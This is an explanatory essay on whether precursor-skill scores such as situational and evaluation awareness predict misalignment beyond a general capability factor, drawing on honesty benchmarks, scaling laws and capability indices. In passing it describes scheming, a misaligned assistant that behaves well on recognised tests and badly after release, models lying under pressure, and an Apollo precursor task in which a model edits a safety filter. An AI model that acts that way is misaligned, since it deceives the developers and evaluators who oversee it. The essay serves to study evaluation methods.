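# Whether precursor-skill scores add information beyond a general capability factor

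## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, vary widely in ability. Researchers who study whether these models behave as their developers intend often rank them from weakest to strongest and check whether a fault, such as lying, becomes rarer or more common as ability increases. They usually measure ability broadly, by the amount of computation used in training or by an overall score built from many tests. A narrower measure is the score on one skill that the fault requires. Researchers disagree about whether the narrow score adds information to the broad one or only repeats it. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to use such scores as early warning of misbehaviour in new models.

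A researcher who has honesty scores for thirty models can plot them against a measure of capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides such data, reporting how often each of thirty widely used models stated falsehoods when pressured to do so. Honesty goes on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis, or capability axis, is used to compare models of different strength, and three measures could go on it. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on any test, but outsiders often have to estimate it or do without. The second is a general capability score, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and the like) into one number. The third is a score for situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of what it is and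 whether someone is testing it.

Someone might choose a situational-awareness score for the axis because a misbehaviour that needs a skill should appear when that skill does, whatever the size of the model. Two models could have the same general capability score even though only one of them can recognise a test. If recognising tests changes how models behave, only the situational-awareness axis will show why these two differ. A sceptic doubts that there are many such pairs, and expects models that do well on ordinary benchmarks to do well on tests of situational awareness too. The thirty points would then fall in much the same order along either axis, and only the axis label would change.

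### Abilities and tendencies

One axis measures abilities, meaning what a model can do, and the other measures tendencies, meaning what it does when it could do otherwise. An alignment property is a measured tendency, such as honesty under pressure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between capabilities, which could allow a system to escape human control, and propensities, which indicate whether it would use them that way.

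The honesty benchmark scores a model's honesty separately from its accuracy, and the two can differ widely. Each item rests on a checkable proposition, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The testers first raise the proposition in a scenario that rewards a false statement, and record what the model states. They then ask the model about it several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. An item counts as a lie if the statement contradicts the belief, and as an inaccuracy if the belief contradicts the facts, so a model can be honest even when its beliefs are wrong. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, as explained below).

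The honesty score behind that second figure may partly reflect ability, even though it was carefully built to measure tendency. The score is one minus the share of items on which the model lies, and an item on which the model has no consistent belief cannot count as a lie. Weak models may hold fewer consistent beliefs, in which case part of their apparent honesty is ignorance.

### Situational awareness as a precursor skill

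A precursor skill is an ability thought necessary for some kind of misaligned behaviour, though not itself misaligned. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) calls these "but for" skills and illustrates them with a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs to pick locks, which takes knowledge of lock mechanisms and good hand-eye coordination. That coordination in turn requires being able to see or feel the vault. The paper's AI example is scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It places skills such as achieving goals and reasoning about oneself at the harmless end of a scale, and reasoning about who has oversight and how to evade it further along.

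The illustration also gives the sceptic some support. Thieves, surgeons and tennis players all use hand-eye coordination, so a test of it would give little information about burglary in particular. "Can achieve goals" has the same problem because it is close to general capability itself. Lock-picking is more specialised, so a score for it is more likely to distinguish between people who are otherwise equally competent. How much a precursor score can add will depend on how specific the skill is and whether the test measures the specific part.

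Situational awareness has drawn more attention in this debate than any other precursor. It is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats it as a skill that comes in degrees and that behavioural tests can detect. The term does not imply consciousness. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets a demanding standard, under which a model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like it, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and know that these facts concern itself. The paper illustrates the last requirement with a film star who has amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that the star needs daily medication, but does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he might be that man.

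Parts of this definition overlap with general capability almost by construction. Knowing how developers build and test models is technical knowledge, and a strong model is likely to have it for the same reason that it knows chemistry. Self-location is less obviously a result of general capability. A situational-awareness test weighted towards facts about machine learning would therefore favour, by design, the view that its scores add little beyond general capability. Weighting the test towards self-location would be fairer to the opposing view.

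An AI must be able to tell testing from release to deliberately behave well in one and badly in the other. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this matters with a small model of testing. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and will release it only if it never inserts a security flaw. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and it assumes that a misaligned assistant would insert a flaw in 1 per cent of tasks, at random. Such an assistant would pass all the tests with probability 0.99 to the power of 1,000, about 0.00004, so a clean record lowers the odds of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000. This result depends on the assumption that misbehaviour is random. A misaligned assistant that recognises every test can comply 1,000 times and misbehave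 after release, in which case a clean record leaves the odds even.

A skill can be necessary for scheming without being sufficient, however. Kovařík and colleagues list situational awareness, misaligned goals and strategic reasoning as prerequisites for scheming. A model with high situational awareness but no misaligned goals has no reason to scheme. Models that lack situational awareness should therefore scheme little, while models that have it may scheme a lot or not at all. A straight line relating situational awareness to scheming could fit such data badly even if the skill were indispensable.

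The coding example depends on evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that involves telling a test from real use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models (2026)* also treats it as part of situational awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures it by showing a model transcripts of conversations, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asking which is which. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The twelve models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

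This is also an ability, and Li and colleagues distinguish it from a model's propensity to consider whether it is in a test and to act on the conclusion. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study (2026)*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly separates prompted from unprompted evaluation awareness. Prompted evaluation awareness is how well a model distinguishes tests from real use when asked to. Unprompted evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test, which even a model with high prompted awareness may seldom do.

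Situational awareness is therefore a less natural axis for the researcher with thirty honesty scores than it would be for scheming, because a model can lie in a press release without knowing that it is a model. But situational awareness might change the measurement. A model that recognises the honesty test could behave better because someone is watching or, as Li and colleagues point out for tests of tendencies in general, worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The slope could be positive or negative, and a researcher who concludes from it that awareness makes models honest or dishonest may be seeing only an effect on test behaviour.

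### From a table of scores to one number

The general capability score is calculated from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The invented example below has four models and three tests marked out of 100. Its last column shows the result of the calculation that follows.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 30 | −2.24 |
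| B | 50 | 45 | 35 | −0.54 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 55 | 0.54 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 60 | 2.24 |

Correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. In this table, knowledge and coding correlate at 0.96, but mathematics and coding correlate at only 0.67 because B scores higher than C in mathematics and lower in coding. The honesty and accuracy figures above use Spearman's correlation, a variant that replaces each score with its rank and so depends only on how closely the two orderings agree.

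The variance of a column is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. The square of the correlation between two columns is the share of one column's variance that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, called the variance explained. In the invented table, knowledge explains 93 per cent of the variance in coding and mathematics explains 45 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.67, as between mathematics and coding, leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

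A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation earlier components have not captured. The analyst first rescales each benchmark's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that a test with widely spread scores does not dominate. For the first component, the analyst then chooses the weights that make the sum vary most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. For the four models, the weights are 0.61 for knowledge, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.58 for coding. Three equal weights would be 0.58 each, so the first component is very nearly an average of the rescaled scores. It ranks the models in the same order as their plain averages of 30, 43, 50 and 63.

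The three rescaled columns have a total variance of 3, of which the first component captures 2.66, or 89 per cent. The second component captures the remaining 11 per cent. It contrasts coding with mathematics, and B and C are at opposite ends of it. (The third component captures nothing because the invented marks are so regular.) The first component alone shows that C is somewhat stronger than B, but not that B is better at mathematics.

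*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to twelve real benchmarks. The first component explained 70.8 per cent of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3 per cent among 27 base models, which developers have not yet tuned for conversation. Observational scaling laws build on the same method. They are fitted rules that predict a model's performance on a task from its benchmark components instead of its training compute.

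Factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis, assumes that each test score combines a part common to all the tests with a part specific to that test, including measurement noise. It estimates the common part. Principal component analysis summarises all the variation in the scores without separating shared variance from noise. Here, both methods are used to estimate the general capability factor, the single dimension along which models differ most across many benchmarks.

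With these tools, the dispute over the horizontal axis becomes a question about the variance in precursor scores that general capability doesn't explain. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, built precursor tests for scheming. In one of them, a model has to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocks, so it must notice the block and edit the filter. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (Apollo Research, 2025) reports that scores on the precursor tests correlated at 0.816 with an index of general intelligence across 22 models. That is close to the correlation of 0.815 that Ren and colleagues cite in *Safetywashing* between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing. Squaring Apollo's figure gives the share of variance in precursor scores that the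 general index explains, which is about two thirds. The remaining third could reflect a separate skill or measurement error.

On the sceptical view, a precursor-skill score measures only general capability, plus noise. On the rival view, the score adds information (which can mean more than one thing), because models of equal general capability differ in the skill and those differences are related to how they behave.

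## The general capability factor and observational scaling laws

Whether a precursor score adds information depends on how well general capability already predicts the outcome, so researchers need a standard way to make that prediction. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) provided one in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They wanted to forecast how language models would perform on difficult tasks without paying to train new ones, a purpose unrelated to alignment.

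### From training compute to capability components

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's errors to its training compute. A developer trains a family of models, which share a recipe but differ in size, then plots error against compute on logarithmic scales and extends the line to larger models. Most families are small, so the line is fitted to very few points. Meta released Llama-2, for example, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Pooling families would add points, but developers differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, Falcon 180B used 4.5 times as much training compute as Llama-2 70B, yet the two scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge (69.6 and 69.8 per cent).

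Ruan and colleagues got round this by measuring a model's scale by its benchmark scores. They gathered results for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, three tests of common-sense reasoning (ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande), GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for programming, XWinograd for multilingual ability, and TruthfulQA for truthfulness. The first principal component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance in these scores, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The first is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, which they interpret as general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

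Three models from the same data show what the smaller components pick up. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama-2 models further, largely on code.

| Model | MMLU (knowledge) | HellaSwag (common sense) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 43.8 | 77.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 69.8 | 87.3 | 29.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31.1 | 60.8 | 33.5 |

CodeLlama 7B is the weakest of the three on knowledge and common sense, but it beats a model ten times its size at programming, so no single ranking of these models is right for every column. The example also shows how a model can be better at one skill than its general capability would suggest. Its developer trained it specifically for programming, which apparently made it somewhat worse at everything else.

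The 97 per cent figure is good evidence about knowledge, reasoning and coding scores, but much weaker evidence about truthfulness. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance before the analysis, because most scores already lie between 0 and 1. A benchmark with half the spread of another therefore contributes only a quarter as much variance. HellaSwag scores in their data run from about 0.27 to 0.89, while TruthfulQA scores run only from about 0.32 to 0.60. Three components could capture nearly all of the total variance and still miss much of what separates models on TruthfulQA, the closest benchmark in the set to an alignment measure.

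### The three equations

Ruan and colleagues connect the components to benchmarks, to compute and to new tasks with one equation each. The paper writes them in terms of error rates, but they are easier to follow in terms of scores. For benchmarks, the equation is

B ≈ g₁S₁ + g₂S₂ + g₃S₃

where B is a model's score on one benchmark (measured from the average model), S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's positions on the three components, and the weights g belong to the benchmark. An analyst can calculate a model's position on the components from its benchmark scores alone. That makes the method usable for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

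Within a family, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

Within a family, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to S. The slope θ and the starting point ν differ between families, to allow for developers who get more or less from their compute. Ruan and colleagues found that this line explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the first component within each family they compared (an R squared above 0.9). The fit was generally looser for the other two components. For families with only three models, a high R squared is weak evidence, because a straight line will fit three steadily rising points well whatever the true relationship. Larger families, such as Pythia with eight models, test the line more stringently.

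The equation for a new task is

T ≈ σ(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a)

where T is the score on the task and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This function turns any number into one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A weighted sum of 0 gives a predicted score of 50 per cent, a sum of 1 gives 73 per cent and a sum of 2 gives 88 per cent. The weights b and the constant a belong to the task and are the same for all families. An analyst estimates them from models whose scores on the task are known, then uses them to predict the score of any other model that has taken the ordinary benchmarks.

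For most tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the performance of the 30 larger ones. Several of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, had been labelled emergent by earlier researchers because small models perform near chance on them and larger ones suddenly do well. Predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from compute. The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024, before checking them against 20 models released by that September. The curves predicted performance on the emergent tasks well. They were somewhat inaccurate for school mathematics when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, but still better than predictions from compute.

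This makes it fairly hard for a precursor score to add information. The success in predicting emergent tasks also weakens one argument for using precursors. An ability that seems to appear suddenly when plotted against compute may rise smoothly when plotted against the general components, so a sudden jump in some misbehaviour would not by itself show that it depends on a special skill.

### Why the minor components matter

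Ruan and colleagues then predicted how well models work as agents, systems that carry out a task over many rounds by taking actions. They used 27 instruction-tuned models (tuned to follow requests, as chatbots are) and two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. For each collection, they held back the top tenth of models, which included GPT-4 both times, and fitted the curve to the rest. The curve predicted the held-back models' performance accurately, but results from a handful of models are weak evidence.

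They then translated the component weights back into weights on the original benchmarks. Programming, as measured by HumanEval, had a large weight for both AgentBench and AgentBoard. General knowledge also counted for AgentBench, and school mathematics for AgentBoard. Yet among the base models, the two components that emphasise coding together explain only about 17 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores. The share of variance that a component explains depends on which benchmarks are in the table, and it can be a poor guide to how well the component predicts something outside the table.

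An analyst who kept only the first component could not have found this. The first component is a fixed weighted sum of the benchmarks, and multiplying it by b₁ changes all the weights in the same proportion, so programming would have the same importance relative to common sense whether the analyst was predicting agent work, translation or honesty. With two or three components, the analyst can combine them differently for each task, so programming can count for more in some predictions than in others. In the invented table of models A to D, the first component always places C above B. Adding the second component, which contrasts coding with mathematics, makes it possible to predict that B will score above C on a mathematical task.

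Ruan and colleagues compared predictions using one to four components. Two or three worked best for agents, and three gave the most reliable results across all their tasks. The weights also changed with the prompting method. When models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, general knowledge and programming became more important to the prediction. These results show that the first component leaves out information that matters for prediction. They don't prove that programming skill makes a model a good agent, since a developer might train for both at once.

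Whether a precursor score adds information depends heavily on how many components the analyst controls for. Suppose a situational-awareness score improves the prediction of some alignment property after controlling for the first component. The score might be measuring self-knowledge, or it might be measuring technical knowledge that strong programming models have. If it is measuring technical knowledge, the second and third components would have given the same improvement without a new test. A study that controls only for the first component cannot separate these explanations.

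Later forecasters have nevertheless tended to use simpler methods. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) kept only the first component to forecast the performance of the best agents. They tested this approach on 38 models from a public leaderboard, fitting curves to older models and predicting newer models' scores on six benchmarks. When predicting each benchmark, they left it out of the component. The typical error was 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.080 for predictions from Elo ratings (which rank chatbots by how often people prefer their answers), 0.102 from training compute, and 0.146 from release date.

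One component therefore does well, at least on that leaderboard. But the leaderboard's six benchmarks test things like following instructions, mathematics and scientific knowledge, not agent work, and Pimpale and colleagues did not compare one component with three. Their results don't show whether the smaller components would again have helped with agents. For their agent forecasts, they used Elo instead of the component because many leading models lacked the necessary benchmark scores. They predicted Elo from release date, then agent performance from Elo.

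Elo and the first component are both supposed to measure general capability, and in these data one explains 74 per cent of the variance in the other, a correlation of 0.86. Apollo reported a slightly lower correlation, 0.816, between its scheming precursors and a general index, although the samples differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Apollo's correlation leaves a third of the variance in precursor scores unexplained, which is less remarkable given that one measure of general capability leaves a quarter of the variance in another unexplained.

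The agent results also show that the tools and instructions around a model can nearly double its score. With a simple set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026, 54 per cent for simple set-ups and 87 per cent for the best ones. Two models with the same general score could likewise differ on a precursor test merely because testers put more work into the set-up for one of them.

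### Other estimates of the factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied language models the way researchers study human intelligence. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates so that popular designs would not carry extra weight. They then compared the remaining 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, whereas tests of human mental abilities typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in human samples.

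The comparison with people probably makes the models' general factor look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 tests consist of MMLU questions, and none measures spatial ability, which good human test batteries include. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor. They also point out that most of the tests are very long and therefore measure with little noise. The mean correlation among the six shortest was 0.63.

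Even with such similar tests, a model with a single factor fitted poorly, scoring 0.81 on a fit index for which 0.95 is the usual standard. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it (reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics), but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a model in which all the tests reflect general ability and the knowledge and reading tests also share a second ability. They also had to let three pairs of closely related tests overlap beyond what these abilities explain. The second ability explains roughly a quarter of the variance in the knowledge and reading tests, so a very strong general factor can evidently coexist with a narrower one too large to dismiss as noise.

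The study also found that the number of parameters in a model correlated at only 0.54 with its general factor score, so size explains less than a third of the variance in general ability. If model size is used as the capability axis, a precursor score could easily improve on its predictions just by measuring general capability better.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied a much smaller sample of 29 models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They extracted three factors, which, according to Ruan and colleagues, account for 82 per cent of the variation on HELM, a large collection of tests. An earlier analysis by Ilić alone attributed 85 per cent of performance on two leaderboards to a single factor, compared with 65.6 per cent in his later work with Gignac. These shares depend on which models and tests the researchers include, and on whether the method separates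 shared variance from noise. Anyone testing a precursor needs to estimate the general factor among the models given the precursor test, because a figure from another sample may be far off.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, which is hard to obtain for models from different years. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, so old and new models have often taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general capability score designed for this situation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 source benchmarks.

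The method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. If some students sat both papers, their marks show which was harder, and the examiners can then put all the students on one scale. The index does the same with models and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is again the logistic function. Capability belongs to the model, while slope and difficulty belong to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's example is a pair of benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, and from 25 to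 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

The raw scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with a single capability score can still get very different results on different benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, at about 142, scored 78 per cent on a set of mock competition problems in mathematics and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. A gap like this may reflect only the difficulty of the tests rather than an unusual mix of skills, so a comparison of precursor scores with ordinary benchmark scores has to account for difficulty.

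The current version of the index is Bayesian. It estimates a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, and reports the mean and the middle 90 per cent. In Epoch AI's published estimates, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7, with a range of 140.9 to 143.7, and the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with a range of 142.6 to 147.3. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the range for Gemini covers about four months of progress. Researchers can therefore match models on general capability only to within a few points.

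A more basic difference is that the index assumes a single dimension, while the analysis by Ruan and colleagues allowed for several and found two useful beyond the first. The ECI formula gives each model only one capability value, so any narrower ability appears as a poor fit to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

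Epoch AI justifies the single dimension by pointing to the correlations between benchmarks. Across the 17 benchmarks it compared (15 according to its notes on method), the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small gap between the last two figures is the best argument for a general factor here, because it means that rankings agree almost as closely across categories as within them. But with a correlation of 0.68, models can still rank quite differently from one category to another.

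In the same comparison, individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Apollo's correlation of 0.816 between its precursor tests and a different general index is within that range but below the median. The benchmark correlations are somewhat inflated because each benchmark is an input to the index. This rough comparison suggests that the scheming precursors are about as closely tied to general capability as an ordinary benchmark is.

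All these correlations depend on how different the models are. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlation. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the comparison, covers only models released since December 2024, and their order is more likely to change from test to test. A correlation could therefore be high across six years of models but much lower among the models developers are releasing now, where an early warning would be useful. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common, so individual correlations are uncertain.

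### Skills measured against the index

*Domain-specific ECI* describes the separate indices that Epoch AI added in 2026 for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 has the mathematics scores expected of a model with a general index of 160. Because the mathematics and software benchmarks also feed into the general index, the gap between the two numbers somewhat understates how unusual the model is. The scaling also makes each field's index rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the method can show that one model is unusually good at mathematics, but not that models as a whole are improving faster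 at mathematics than in general.

Cybersecurity required a different approach because the general index contains almost no benchmarks for it. The analysts added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and re-estimated all the difficulties and slopes before calculating the field's index. This is the closest existing precedent for a precursor index, because the general benchmarks can't substitute for tests of situational awareness either. Researchers could add such tests in the same way and look for models whose situational-awareness index differs from their general one. They would need several tests with scores for many models. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field before publishing a model's index for that field.

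Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, across most generations, Anthropic's Claude models have scored higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. A gap that recurs in model after model is hard to attribute to noise in any one test. Anthropic may have trained its models to be better programmers, or the models may have become better at the kinds of problem in these particular benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for benchmarks. The mathematics gap may not be permanent. In Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index is within one point of the general index, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the general scores of models such as o1.

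## What the general factor reflects

Whether a precursor skill can vary independently of the general capability factor depends on what produces the factor. If one underlying ability produces all of a strong model's skills, a precursor skill such as situational awareness should rise with it, and a separate score would be nearly redundant. If developers instead improve many unrelated skills at once, a skill that nobody trains for could lag behind the rest. Skills might also correlate because the models being compared differ in size or were released years apart. The correlations would then be weaker among models of similar size or age.

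Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts the main objection, raised by the psychologist Thomson in 1916, that tests will correlate if they merely draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. For example, if two tests each draw on 50 skills picked at random from the same 100 unrelated skills, they will share about 25 skills and correlate at about 0.5, which is roughly the level psychologists find in people. A strong general factor can therefore appear even if there is no general ability.

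### One ability, or many skills improved together

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. It concluded that many benchmarks measure the same underlying thing. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may outweigh any others because all language models begin by learning to predict Internet text. The paper checks this idea on five MMLU subjects, which is a narrow test because all five are parts of the same exam.

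In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities and each takes separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. AI has at times resembled each world. AlphaGo fit the contingent one, since it played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early large language models fit the deep one, since they learned from largely unselected web text and beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

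The two worlds differ most in skills that developers have no reason to train. Customers will pay for better coding, but few want a model that is better at recognising safety tests. In the deep world, that skill would improve anyway as models became more capable. In the contingent world, it would depend on whether training for something else happened to teach it, so two models with the same general score could differ widely in it.

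Burnham analysed the data behind the Epoch index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were still missing, so he filled in each one with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models, a method known as nearest-neighbour imputation. He then ran a principal component analysis. The first component had fairly even positive weights on its main benchmarks and captured about half the variance, well below the nearly 80 per cent that Ruan and colleagues found, perhaps because these benchmarks are more varied and include computer use, video and games.

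To judge which components were real, Burnham compared them with components of random data of the same shape. Random columns correlate slightly by chance, so even noise produces components of some size. A real component should be larger. The first component passed this test easily, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

Models that score high on the second component tend to be good at office tasks and computer use, and bad at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham regards this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

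Two features of the method make the second component hard to judge. Imputation may exaggerate it, because if the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores will be filled with typical Claude scores. The comparison with random data may understate it. The first component explains half the variance, which leaves less for the second than in random data, where no component dominates. Even a real second component could therefore fall short of the random benchmark.

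Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence for the contingent world, although such training could still improve other skills. He suggests a more direct test: find a benchmark for something unusual that models were not trained on, and see whether its scores correlate with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training covered. A test of a precursor skill could work if developers had not trained models in that skill, either deliberately or by accident.

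*AGC-Bench* (2026) addresses a similar question about creativity. Across 83 models and six creative domains, a single factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance. To check whether this factor was just general capability, the researchers removed the part of each score that fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) predicted, then repeated the analysis. A single factor still explained 76.8 per cent of the remaining variance, and the paper concludes that creativity is not merely fluid reasoning.

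The second percentage is a share of the variance left after the researchers removed reasoning, not of the original variance in creativity. Even if reasoning had explained 95 per cent of the variance in every creativity score, a single factor could have explained 76.8 per cent of the remaining 5. The result is evidence that the six sets of leftover scores have something in common, but it doesn't show how large those leftovers are. What they share could also be some part of general capability that the reasoning measure missed.

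### How much of the factor is model size

Larger language models do better on almost every test, so size alone would make test scores correlate even if the skills had nothing else in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor models wrongly treat this effect as an ability. A factor model uses only the test scores and finds the hidden variables that best account for their correlations. Anything that raises all the scores together, whether an ability or a design choice such as the number of parameters, will end up in the largest factor. This problem doesn't arise when psychologists test people, because people don't have a parameter count.

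Kearns analysed scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The scores came from 4,395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. Model size explained 47 per cent of the variance in that factor, which is substantial but less than half.

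A simpler check in the same thesis supports the same conclusion. Kearns predicted each task score from model size, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If model size were the only reason task scores correlated, the average would have fallen to about zero.

Some of the remaining 0.48 may still be due to scale, because Kearns controlled only for the number of parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of training text. Shared origins may also contribute. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on the same leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models. Models derived from the same base probably share strengths and weaknesses whatever their size.

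Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, gives size its own place in the equations:

capability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

task score = weighted sum of capabilities + task-specific error

There are several capabilities, each with its own w, the rate at which that capability grows with size. The remainder is how much better or worse a model is than its size predicts. Kearns also adjusted the task scores for guessing and put them on a logistic scale, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow.

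This model replaced the dominant factor with three sizeable ones, which account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns describes them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning combined with a feel for meaning, and keeping track of a situation over several steps. Kearns concludes from this that the general factor was illusory and was a proxy for size.

Another of Kearns's results undermines that conclusion. A version with the logistic scale but without model size also produced three main factors (41, 37 and 14 per cent). The change of scale had therefore split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. All three factors in the full model also depend on size, which explains between 38 and 55 per cent of the variance in each. Abilities that all grow with size will correlate, so there could still be a higher-order general factor.

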